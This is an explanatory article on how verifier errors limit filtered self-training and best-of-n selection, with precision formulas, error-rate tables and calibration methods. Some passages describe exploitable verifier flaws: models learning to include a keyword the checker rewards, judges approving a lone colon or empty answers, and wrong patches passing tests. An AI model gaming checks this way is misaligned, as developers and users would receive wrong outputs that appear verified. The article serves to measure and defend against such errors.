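# How verifier errors limit filtered self-training and best-of-n selection

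## Sampling, checking and the two kinds of verifier error

Filtered self-training and best-of-n selection are methods for getting better results from a language model without writing better training data by hand. Both rely on sampling and checking, because a model that usually fails at a problem may still solve it occasionally, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A developer samples many outputs, runs an automatic check on them and keeps those that pass or score highest. The developer then submits one of these as the answer (best-of-n selection) or trains the model on them (filtered self-training). The model that produces the samples is called the generator, and whatever judges them is called the verifier. The verifier can be a set of unit tests (short tests that run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones), a script that compares a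 final answer with an answer key, a proof checker, or a second language model.

Real verifiers accept some wrong outputs (false positives) and reject some right ones (false negatives). A false negative usually means only that another sample is needed. A false positive reaches the user or enters the training set as if it were right, and drawing more samples does not fix this.

### Submitting what passes, or training on it

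One task in HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The generator writes a program, and a harness runs it against the task's unit tests. If a test fails, the harness discards the program and the generator writes another, until one passes or the budget runs out. The first program to pass becomes the submission. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies this procedure. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large-scale example. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, generated up to millions of programs per problem, discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by their behaviour on further inputs and submitted at most ten.

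Math problems with an answer key illustrate the other use, filtered self-training. The generator writes several worked solutions to each problem, and a script extracts each final answer and compares it with the key. The developer keeps the solutions whose answers match and fine-tunes the generator on them, which means training it further on those texts. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early method that repeats this process. The fine-tuned model writes the solutions for the next round, but each round of training starts again from the original model.

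Data of this kind is now routine in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable one. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), developers sampled several responses per prompt from a partly trained model and kept only the correct ones, which supplied about 600,000 of the roughly 800,000 fine-tuning examples. *GLM-5* (2026) reports using the same technique for logical reasoning, coding and agent tasks. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a much smaller fine-tuning set of 1,036 reasoning traces that a model had itself produced on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all ending in the right answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) filters the output of a separate teacher model, keeping runs on video questions only if the answer matched the reference and the required tools had worked. This is distillation rather than self-training, but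 false positives enter the training set in the same way.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is closely related to filtered self-training, but it turns the verifier's verdict into a reward of 1 or 0. Zelikman and colleagues explain that a reward of 0 removes a wrong sample's contribution to the gradient of expected reward, which has the same effect as filtering it out. Most current RLVR algorithms don't match filtering exactly because they first subtract the group's average reward, which trains the model away from rejected outputs instead of only discarding them. Much of the research on verifier errors comes from RLVR, so this difference matters when applying its findings to filtering.

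### One thousand samples

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs and 200 of them are correct. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong output | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The base rate, p, is the share of samples that are correct before filtering, here 0.2. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct sample, here 180/200 = 0.9. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it accepts a wrong one, here 80/800 = 0.1.

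The acceptance rate is the share of all samples that get through:

acceptance rate = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26

The developer draws about four samples for each survivor. Precision is the share of survivors that are correct, 180/260, or about 0.69. About three in ten of the outputs the verifier accepts are therefore wrong, even though it is wrong about only one output in ten overall.

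The Youden index, J = TPR − FPR, puts into one number how strongly the verdict depends on correctness. Here it is 0.8, and for a perfect verifier it is 1. At zero the verdict carries no information: a verifier that accepted 30% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones would pass 60 and 240, and one survivor in five would be correct, just as before the filtering. Below zero, the verifier accepts wrong outputs more readily than right ones. (Papers that work with the false-negative rate, 1 − TPR, write the same index as 1 minus the two error rates.)

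Coverage, also called pass@n, is the probability that at least one of n samples is correct, and it doesn't depend on the verifier. If each sample for a problem is independently correct with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so ten samples at p = 0.2 give 0.89. When problems differ in difficulty, average coverage is lower than the formula gives for the average p, because many samples go to problems that the first one or two already solved. Li and colleagues treat coverage as an upper bound on what any selection from the same samples can reach. They also report a stricter measure, the share of problems solved when the system may submit only ten of its samples.

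All of this assumes that somebody knows which 200 outputs are correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical ground-truth verifier, which in practice is often too expensive to use or impossible to build. Developers also have to choose what counts as correct, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, points out. A right answer reached through faulty steps is a true positive if the developer cares only about the final answer, but a false positive if the reasoning must also be valid. The distinction matters for filtered self-training because the model trains on the whole solution. STaR assumes that reasoning which ends in the right answer tends to be better, but one of its datasets consists of five-way multiple-choice questions, on which a blind guess is right one time in five.

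Even a proof checker depends on how the problem is formalized. Stroebl and colleagues class it as an oracle, a verifier without false positives, and they are right as far as the formal statement goes. But the checker verifies only that the proof establishes that statement. If the statement mistranslates the original problem, a valid proof may not solve that problem.

### Two quantities called "false positive rate"

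In the table, the verifier accepts 80 of the 800 wrong outputs, or 10%. Those 80 make up 31% of the 260 outputs it accepts. The literature uses "false positive rate" for both percentages.

Egashira and colleagues and Gupta and Joshi use the first meaning, which is also the standard one in statistics. Li and colleagues use the second. They took 50 problems that one of their smaller models had solved according to the tests and read one passing program for each. On HumanEval, 30% of the accepted programs they read were wrong. This inspection could not show what share of all wrong programs HumanEval's tests accept, because they did not read any programs that the tests had rejected.

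Stroebl and colleagues use both quantities in one paper. The false positive rate they plot is the share of wrong programs among those that passed. Their mathematical appendix uses "completeness" for the TPR and "soundness" for the probability of rejecting a wrong solution, so one minus soundness is the FPR in the other sense, the share of wrong solutions that pass.

From here on, "false-positive rate" (FPR) always means the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery rate, appears as one minus precision. Confusing the two can lead to serious errors, because the false discovery rate depends on how many wrong outputs the generator supplies as well as on the verifier. With the same verifier, a weaker generator can raise the false discovery rate while the FPR stays the same.

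### Verdicts and scores

Unit tests and answer keys normally return yes or no, but other verifiers return a numerical score. The most common of these is the reward model, which is trained to predict how good a person would find a response. A score can also come from a fixed rule. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* uses one for a task in which the model tracks an object through a video, grading how closely the predicted track follows the real one.

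A threshold turns a score into a verdict. The same NVIDIA team, for example, had a language model judge whether free-form answers were equivalent to the reference, and required a reported confidence of at least 0.90. Each threshold has its own TPR and FPR. A higher threshold accepts fewer wrong outputs and usually fewer right ones too. Plotting TPR against FPR for all thresholds gives the verifier's ROC curve, and a yes/no verifier is a single point on the same graph.

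The selection rule depends on whether the verifier gives a yes/no verdict or a score. With a yes/no verifier, the natural procedure is rejection sampling, which means drawing outputs until the verifier accepts one, or drawing a batch and keeping whatever it accepts. With a scored verifier, it is best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs y₁, …, yₙ for a prompt x and submitting the one with the highest score r(x, yᵢ). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model's role here as reranking finished outputs, rather than serving as a training target. Rejection sampling can return nothing, which is sometimes the right outcome, whereas best-of-n always submits an output, even when all n are wrong, because it compares candidates only with one another.

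*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers write "rejection sampling" when they mean best-of-n. In Monte Carlo statistics, where the term comes from, it means drawing from a convenient distribution and keeping each draw with a probability chosen so that the kept draws follow a different target distribution. Filtering by a yes/no verifier is the special case in which that probability is always 1 or 0 and the target is the generator's own distribution restricted to the outputs the verifier accepts.

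### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

The TPR and FPR measure how often a verifier errs, but not which outputs it gets wrong. When a model is trained on the outputs that pass, where the verifier's errors fall can matter as much as the rates.

Egashira and colleagues call a verifier's error random when its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and not on the question or anything else about the output. A tired examiner who occasionally ticks the wrong box makes this kind of error. The mistake could fall on any script, and a second marking would probably correct it. Researchers simulate such errors by flipping a correct verdict with a fixed probability.

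A systematic error is tied to some property of the output or the question, so it recurs. If the key is "1/2" and the checker compares strings, it will reject "0.5" every time. The standard tests for the HumanEval task with the positive numbers err in the other direction, by accepting a wrong program. They contain only whole numbers, and Stroebl and colleagues show a generated program that passes them even though it converts every number to an integer and so gets decimals wrong. It will pass again if the tests are rerun. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is about persistent false positives like this one, which come with the test suites people actually use and are tied to particular tasks.

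Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors in a controlled setting by adding them to an exact verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version rejected correct answers that used a certain mathematical bracket, and another rejected those written in English. A third accepted wrong answers close enough to the true sum, and a fourth accepted any output that contained a chosen keyword.

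The keyword is an example of an exploitable error, a systematic false positive that the model can learn to trigger. Similarly, if a teacher gives full marks to every essay longer than two pages, pupils will soon write long essays. Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that can be made to approve a response containing only a colon. Whether such a flaw is exploitable also depends on the generator, because Gupta and Joshi's definition requires the model to produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A flaw that one model never triggers may therefore seriously damage the training of another.

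According to *GLM-5*, reward models that score only the outcome give steady signals but are easier to exploit, while language models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit but vary more from one judgement to the next. Choosing between them therefore partly means choosing between exploitable errors and errors that are closer to random.

A measured error rate is also less useful when errors are systematic. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) observes that methods which correct training for noisy verdicts take error rates as input, whereas an analysis of systematic error also needs the shape of the error. Random errors leave the TPR and FPR fixed as the generator changes, but with systematic errors both rates are averages over the generator's current outputs. Suppose the verifier from the table also accepts everything containing a certain phrase, which no output has used so far. If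 half of the 800 wrong outputs began to use it, the verifier would accept those 400 and, as before, a tenth of the other 400. Its FPR would rise from 0.1 to 0.55 even though the verifier itself had not changed.

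## When filtering helps: precision against the base rate

In the example of 1,000 samples, filtering raised the share of correct outputs from 20% to 69%. The same verifier would yield a much lower share with a weaker generator, and some verifiers wouldn't raise the share with any generator. For a single problem, the share after filtering depends only on the base rate, the TPR and the FPR.

### The basic condition

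Bayes' rule gives

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The denominator is the acceptance rate, which is a weighted average of TPR and FPR. Dividing both sides by p gives

precision / p = TPR / acceptance rate

The right-hand side exceeds 1 exactly when TPR is above that average, that is, when TPR > FPR. So any verifier with a positive Youden index J improves the odds, provided the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If J is negative, filtering worsens them, and a developer who knew this would do better to keep the rejected outputs instead.

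The size of the gain also follows from the formula:

precision − p = p·(1 − p)·J / acceptance rate

For the verifier in the example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.26, or 0.49.

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. If p is 0.2, the odds that an output is correct are 1:4. Filtering multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR, which is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds become 9:4, so precision is 9/13, or 0.69. If the generator is right only 2% of the time, filtering raises the odds from 1:49 to 9:49, and precision is 9/58, or 0.155. In 1,000 samples, the verifier would accept 18 of the 20 correct outputs and 98 of the 980 wrong ones. Filtering raises the share of correct outputs nearly eightfold, but about five in six accepted outputs are still wrong.

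Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a single problem, this precision equals the accuracy of drawing outputs until the verifier accepts one. If the number of draws is capped, accuracy rises toward this precision as the cap increases. Drawing until acceptance takes an average of 1/(acceptance rate) draws, or about four at p = 0.2 and about nine at p = 0.02.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the result as a shortfall from perfect accuracy. If nothing limits how far selection may depart from the generator's usual outputs, the shortfall is (1 − p)·(1 − p·J / acceptance rate). Here p·J / acceptance rate is the fraction by which filtering reduces the error rate. In the example it is 62%, because wrong outputs fall from 80% of all outputs to 31% of accepted ones. The formula is linear in J only if the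 acceptance rate stays fixed, and a change in TPR or FPR usually changes both J and the acceptance rate.

### How small the false-positive rate must be

For 90% precision, the odds that a sample is correct after filtering must be 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio must therefore be at least 9·(1 − p)/p, where p is the base rate. This minimum grows quickly as the base rate falls.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Largest FPR if TPR = 1 | Largest FPR if TPR = 0.9 | Largest FPR if TPR = 0.5 |
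|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 11% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 0.2 | 36 | 2.8% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 81 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.62% |
| 0.05 | 171 | 0.58% | 0.53% | 0.29% |
| 0.02 | 441 | 0.23% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 891 | 0.11% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Halving the TPR lowers precision as much as doubling the FPR. In practice the TPR matters much less, because it can't rise above 1, while the FPR can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. At p = 0.02, raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1 lifts precision only from 0.155 to 0.17. Cutting the FPR from 10% to 1% instead lifts it to 0.65. Even a verifier that rejects half of the correct outputs reaches 0.51 if it accepts only 1% of the wrong ones. The developer has to sample more with such a low TPR, because that verifier accepts only about one output in 50.

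Language models that check answers without a key have been far from these ratios. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) measured how well Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, judged its own solutions when it checked each one 20 times. On hard questions from the MATH benchmark, it accepted 86% of correct solutions and 17% of wrong ones. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, it accepted 93% and 7%, though these figures rest on only 120 responses to six questions. (The paper swaps the usual labels and calls a rejected correct answer a false positive.) These rates give likelihood ratios of about 5 and 13. At those ratios, 90% precision requires a generator that is already right on 64% of its attempts at the MATH questions and 40% at the AIME questions.

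The main prompt for the check included an instruction to rewrite each solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs before looking for errors. Without that instruction, the AIME likelihood ratio fell from 13 to about 7.

### The condition must hold within each problem

All these formulas apply to one problem at a time. Error rates pooled across many problems can make a useless verifier look good. Suppose a generator writes 100 outputs for an easy problem, which it gets right 90% of the time, and 100 for a hard one, which it gets right 10% of the time. The verifier accepts 90% of the outputs on the easy problem and 10% on the hard one, regardless of whether they are correct.

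| | Correct | Wrong | Accepted correct | Accepted wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 90 | 10 | 81 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Hard problem | 10 | 90 | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 82 | 18 | 0.82 |

In the pooled data, the TPR is 0.82, the FPR is 0.18, and filtering raises precision from 0.5 to 0.82. But the verdict only distinguishes the easy problem from the hard one, so J is zero on either problem alone. A user who samples answers to the hard problem until the verifier accepts one gets a correct answer 10% of the time, the same as without the verifier, but needs ten draws on average instead of one.

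A developer building a training set does get the 0.82, since 82 of the 100 accepted examples are correct. But the developer could have built the same set without a verifier by taking nine examples from the easy problem for every one from the hard problem. With equal numbers from each problem, the share of correct examples returns to one half.

A model's confidence in its own answers often behaves like this verifier. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate their own answers in several ways and used the ratings to weight a majority vote. The ratings that best matched accuracy across the whole dataset improved the vote least. To find out why, the researchers paired correct and wrong answers to the same question. The correct answer had the higher rating in 52% of pairs with the best-calibrated method and in 62% with the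 method that improved the vote most.

Newer models show the same pattern. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They measured certainty by how strongly each model favoured particular next words as it wrote. For every model and every measure, certainty was better at identifying the questions a model tended to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that separation was close to chance.

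The confidence a model states in words may be more informative. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that, with difficulty held constant, a correct attempt had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 74% of the time, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models.

The distinction also affects how to read published gains. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define "verifier gain" as precision minus the generator's accuracy, which is the gain derived above, but they compute precision over a whole dataset. In the two-problem example their measure would be 0.32, although resampling would gain nothing. They compared the measure with the gain from actual resampling for 144 pairs of generator and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and found that the two correlate. This supports using the measure to rank verifiers, but it could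 still overstate the gain for all of them.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid the difficulty by calculating precision for each problem and then averaging. Using 15 models as both generators and verifiers, they found that the TPR rises as problems get easier, while the rate at which verifiers reject wrong answers shows no steady trend with difficulty. Hard problems therefore combine a low base rate with a low TPR. Wrong answers from stronger generators were also harder to catch, so filtering can narrow the gap between generators. With GPT-4o as the verifier, it closed about three quarters of the gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

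### The generation-verification gap

Developers often have no answer key and no stronger model to act as the verifier, so they ask the generator to check its own work. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting gain the generation-verification gap, defined as the accuracy of the outputs that pass the check minus the accuracy of all outputs. The paper applies the filter within each problem before averaging, so the gap in the two-problem example would be zero, as it should be.

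The study measured the gap directly instead of training on the samples that passed the filter and testing the new model, because training can raise scores for other reasons. In the study's own training runs, two models improved by more than the gap could explain. The extra improvement came from learning to put the answer in the required format.

The main experiments used base models (models without post-training) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 responses per question and checked each response once. One method used the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct" as the check. In others, the model wrote a short justification followed by a verdict or a score out of ten, or compared pairs of responses in a knockout tournament.

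On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, filtering with written-out yes/no verdicts raised accuracy by between 1 and about 4 percentage points for nearly every model with more than a billion parameters. Qwen-1.5 72B, for instance, went from 74.6% to 78.1%. If the base rate were 74.6% on every question, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 would produce this gain. The ratio must be higher on some questions, since no filter can help on questions that the model always or never gets right.

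Song and colleagues' detailed results are mixed, although they conclude that small models can't improve themselves this way. The smallest Qwen-2 model, with half a billion parameters, gained 4.6 points with one threshold on the probability of "Correct" and lost 6.6 with another. The choice of method mattered for larger models too. Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6 points with the same kind of check at one threshold but gained 1.8 with written-out verdicts.

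Song and colleagues found a clearer trend when they divided each question's gain by the room left for improvement, which gives the share of errors removed. With written-out scores, this relative gap generally grew with pre-training compute, rising in the Qwen-2 family from 1.6% for the smallest model to 14.3% for the largest. Instruction-tuned Qwen models did not show the trend. When the generator and verifier were different models, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it.

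Sudoku is a natural test of the idea that checking is easier than solving. On 4-by-4 puzzles, Qwen-2 72B went from 8.8% to 25.8%, but most other models gained nothing. Checking a completed grid takes little computation in principle, but a model still has to do it reliably. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but few checked Sudoku grids.

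On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap was close to zero for almost every model. Song and colleagues reasoned that a model either has the fact or lacks it, so checking adds little. But when Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, the models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. The difference usually closed with further training. Tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on past share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers fitted the same pattern. Factual questions can thus have a gap, but only for facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise but not to recall.

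Filtering can exploit only part of that range. As long as a model recognises a fact but almost never produces it, the base rate is near zero, so the filter has very few correct answers to accept. Davidson and colleagues also supplied the wrong answers that the models had to reject, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to spot.

The models also made a systematic error. After training on an updated fact, they gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. This does little harm when a model filters its own outputs, because it no longer produces the old answer. It would matter if the model filtered an older model's outputs.

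### Later results on self-verification

Song and colleagues checked each response once, while Zhao and colleagues used far more computation. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 responses to each question and judge each one up to 50 times, then selected the response with the best average verdict. When the leading responses were nearly tied and gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs. The fairest baseline is majority voting over 200 responses, which needs no verifier.

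| Questions answered correctly | Single response | Majority vote | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

On MATH, voting alone accounts for 34 of the 41 extra correct answers. Verification contributes much more on the harder sets, although each figure comes from a single run and the AIME set is very small. On one AIME problem, one of the 200 responses was right and 124 gave the same wrong answer. The correct response had an average verdict of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the highest-scoring wrong answer. At a base rate of 1 in 200, a yes/no verifier would need a likelihood ratio of about 1,800 for 90% precision. The error rates that Zhao and colleagues measured elsewhere imply a much lower ratio, so this result is a favourable case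 and should not be expected in general.

They also found that drawing more responses made selection more accurate, even on questions where at least one response was already correct. Although more candidates should give the verifier more chances to select a wrong answer, they attribute the gain to some correct solutions being better written, which makes them easier for the model to recognise. The TPR is then an average over correct outputs of uneven quality, and a larger sample is more likely to contain an easily recognised one.

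Zhao and colleagues also collected difficult cases left over from these experiments, each with one correct and one wrong response to the same question. These pairs test the condition within each problem, at a base rate of 50%. GPT-4o accepted 76.5% of the correct responses and 69% of the wrong ones, which would raise precision from 50% to only about 53%. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, accepted 100% of the correct responses and 31% of the wrong ones, which would raise precision to 76%. Both models date from 2024 and the cases were unusually hard, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models perform on ordinary questions.

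Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier in a different model family. Post-training for reasoning made two Qwen families better at solving problems and at accepting correct answers, but they also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers (a higher FPR). The more a verifier's solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

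Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models have less to gain because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. This may also explain the contrast with Song and colleagues, who found that self-verification improved with scale but worked mainly with base models. The results favour using a verifier from another model family when one is available at similar cost.

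### What the condition does not promise

A verifier can satisfy TPR > FPR and still accept almost nothing. Suppose it accepts 1% of correct outputs and 0.1% of wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is 10, slightly better than the verifier in the running example. But at a base rate of 0.02, it accepts about one output in 850, and five out of six accepted outputs are wrong.

Higher precision also doesn't guarantee a useful training signal. Gupta and Joshi show this for reinforcement learning with random verifier errors. The average reward is FPR for a wrong output and TPR for a correct one, so subtracting the group's average reward leaves a signal proportional to the difference, J = TPR − FPR. For the very strict verifier, J is only 0.009, so the signal is less than 1% as strong as with a perfect verifier. In filtered self-training, the accepted samples may come mostly from problems the model already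 solves, as in the two-problem example, and training on those samples improves the model little. For a classifier trained on the accepted samples, the condition for improvement also differs from TPR > FPR.

The condition also applies to only one generator at one point in training. A filter that helps in one round may not help in the next, because the error rates can shift as training changes the outputs. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on GSM8K, with each new model checking its own outputs, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

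## Measuring a verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs

To use the precision formulas, a developer has to estimate the base rate, the TPR and the FPR. Published rates are a poor substitute because they depend on which outputs the verifier was tested on. To measure the rates, the developer samples outputs from the generator, determines which are correct using a more reliable method than the verifier, and compares the verifier's judgments with those labels. This is simple in principle, but it is hard to get enough wrong outputs and trustworthy labels.

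### Drawing and labelling a pilot sample

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calls this a labelled pilot and typically draws 8 to 64 samples per calibration problem. The samples should come from the generator the developer will use, on the kind of problems it will face. In one of Iyengar's tests, small pilots drawn from the oldest of 175 software-engineering systems badly underestimated how many problems the later systems would solve.

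The error rates should also be measured on the verifier in use, with the same settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit, *Where the Verifier Fails*, that tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on the same correct answers, each rewritten in an equivalent form. One configuration accepted 53.8% of them and another accepted 95.2%.

Labels must come from a source that is independent of the verifier and more reliable. If the verifier supplies its own labels, its measured FPR is zero by definition. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the errors they found if HumanEval's tests had served as both verifier and benchmark. When the verifier is a set of unit tests, researchers usually get the labels from a much larger test suite. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, while its extension MBPP+ adds about 105. When the verifier is a language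 model that judges without an answer key, the key can supply the labels. A script that already uses the key is harder to check, because someone must decide whether two differently written answers mean the same thing. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o for this in *From Accuracy to Robustness* and compared its labels with human judgements on 1,000 examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.93.

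When labels are expensive, the developer can label random samples of the accepted and rejected outputs, then scale the results up to each full group. In the earlier example, the verifier accepted 260 of 1,000 outputs. Suppose a reader checks 100 accepted outputs and finds 69 correct, then checks 100 rejected ones and finds 3 correct. Scaling up gives about 179 correct outputs among the 260 accepted and 22 among the 740 rejected, so p is about 0.20, the TPR 0.89 and the FPR 0.10. If the reader had found 6 correct outputs among the rejected ones, the estimated TPR would have been 0.80. Because even rare mistakes in the larger group can change the estimates a lot, more of the labels should go to that group.

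Zhou and colleagues balanced their sample by correctness instead. They drew 64 responses per problem from each model and, where possible, gave the verifiers four correct and four wrong ones. This takes fewer verifier calls and still measures TPR and FPR, but the base rate must be computed from the original 64 responses. When a verifier returned no readable verdict, they counted it as half an acceptance. A developer should count such cases the way the real pipeline treats them, often as rejections.

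### How many labelled outputs are enough

Suppose the pilot contains 300 wrong outputs and the verifier accepts none of them. If the true FPR were f, the probability of this result would be (1 − f)^300, which is 0.049 at f = 1%. A verifier with an FPR of 1% or more would therefore accept at least one wrong output in at least 95% of such pilots, so the developer can take 1% as an upper bound with 95% confidence. If the verifier accepts none of n wrong outputs, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is close to 3.

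Only wrong outputs count towards n. A generator that is right 20% of the time produces 300 wrong outputs in 375 samples, but one that is right 90% of the time needs 3,000 samples to produce as many.

When correct outputs are rarer, the FPR must be bounded more tightly. If 2% of outputs are correct (p = 0.02) and the TPR is 0.9, 90% precision requires an FPR of at most 0.20%. To establish that, the developer needs a pilot with about 1,500 wrong outputs, all of which the verifier rejects. The same pilot would contain only about 30 correct outputs. If the verifier accepted 27 of those, the estimated TPR would be 0.9, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.98.

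An FPR estimate based on only a few false acceptances is quite uncertain. If the verifier accepts 3 of 300 incorrect outputs, the estimated FPR is 1%, with a confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. For a generator with p = 0.02 and a TPR of 0.9, precision could then be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.90.

These intervals assume independent outputs, and outputs for the same problem are rarely independent. Suppose the 300 wrong outputs came from 30 problems, ten from each, and the verifier always treated wrong answers to the same problem alike. The pilot would then contain only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound would be nearly 10%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* shows how much this matters in real data. Its author audited 2,821 programs and classified 47.6% of them as truly wrong. A calculation that treated the programs as independent would give an interval of about 46% to 49%.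 The author resampled whole tasks instead and obtained 36% to 61%. For a fixed labelling budget, a few samples from each of many problems therefore reveal more than many samples from a few. (Resampling fails when the verifier accepted nothing, because every resample also contains zero acceptances. Applying the 3/n rule to the number of problems is a cautious alternative.)

Rates for individual problems are noisier still. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes a task where none of four accepted programs was wrong, but the true share of wrong programs could still be as high as 60%. Iyengar handles this with empirical Bayes estimation, which first estimates how a rate varies across all problems and then pulls each problem's estimate towards that distribution, most strongly where there are few samples.

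The per-problem rates are still worth estimating, because false positives tend to concentrate on certain problems. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a check before training flagged 77 of 250 tasks. During training, 45.9% of the accepted programs on those tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Pooled rates may also describe different sets of problems, because a pooled FPR gives most weight to problems with many wrong outputs, usually the hard ones, while a pooled TPR gives most weight to the easy ones. Iyengar used pooled rates to predict the gain from extra judge calls on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the prediction was about twice the actual gain. Averaging over each calibration problem's own rates reduced the error to 0.2 percentage points.

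### Measured rates by type of verifier

| Verifier and outputs | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted (FPR) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checkers, mathematics | 14% on average | not given; precision above 99% | Huang and colleagues |
| Rule-based answer checker, general science | 53% | not given | Huang and colleagues |
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | Gupta and Joshi |
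| HumanEval unit tests, Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 25% | Stroebl and colleagues |
| HumanEval unit tests, 17 generators | not given | 1.5% to 31% | Iyengar |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Eight language-model judges, MATH-500 | 6.9% | 50.7% | Iyengar |
| AceMath-7B reward model, artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | Gupta and Joshi |

Rule-based answer checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers written in another form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". Huang and colleagues tested three widely used checkers and found that the TPR fell to 0.78 on the hardest of their mathematics datasets. Precision above 99% doesn't imply a tiny FPR. If 90% of outputs are correct and the checker accepts 86% of the correct ones, 99% precision means an FPR of nearly 8%. Rule-based checkers can also systematically accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi mention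 one that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger.

Unit tests usually err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. On MBPP, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This is a share of accepted programs, not an FPR. Gupta and Joshi also report an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, in which a deliberate search found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This is the share of tasks that are vulnerable, and it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary generator would produce such a patch. Errors also depend on who writes the tests. In the same audit, 61.9% of the replacement tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the known correct patch.

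Language-model judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers. The eight judges in Iyengar's data accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. The two MATH-500 rows from Gupta and Joshi allow a fairer comparison because they come from the same experiment, by Cai and colleagues. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, while the language model accepted a third of them. The AceMath row is an exception, but its wrong answers were artificial, and a generator's own mistakes may be more convincing.

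Some verifiers accept answers with no content. Huang and colleagues found this weakness in every verifier they tested that writes out its reasoning, while verifiers that output only a verdict were much less vulnerable. A pilot of ordinary outputs won't reveal the problem if the generator never produces such answers, so a developer has to test for it separately.

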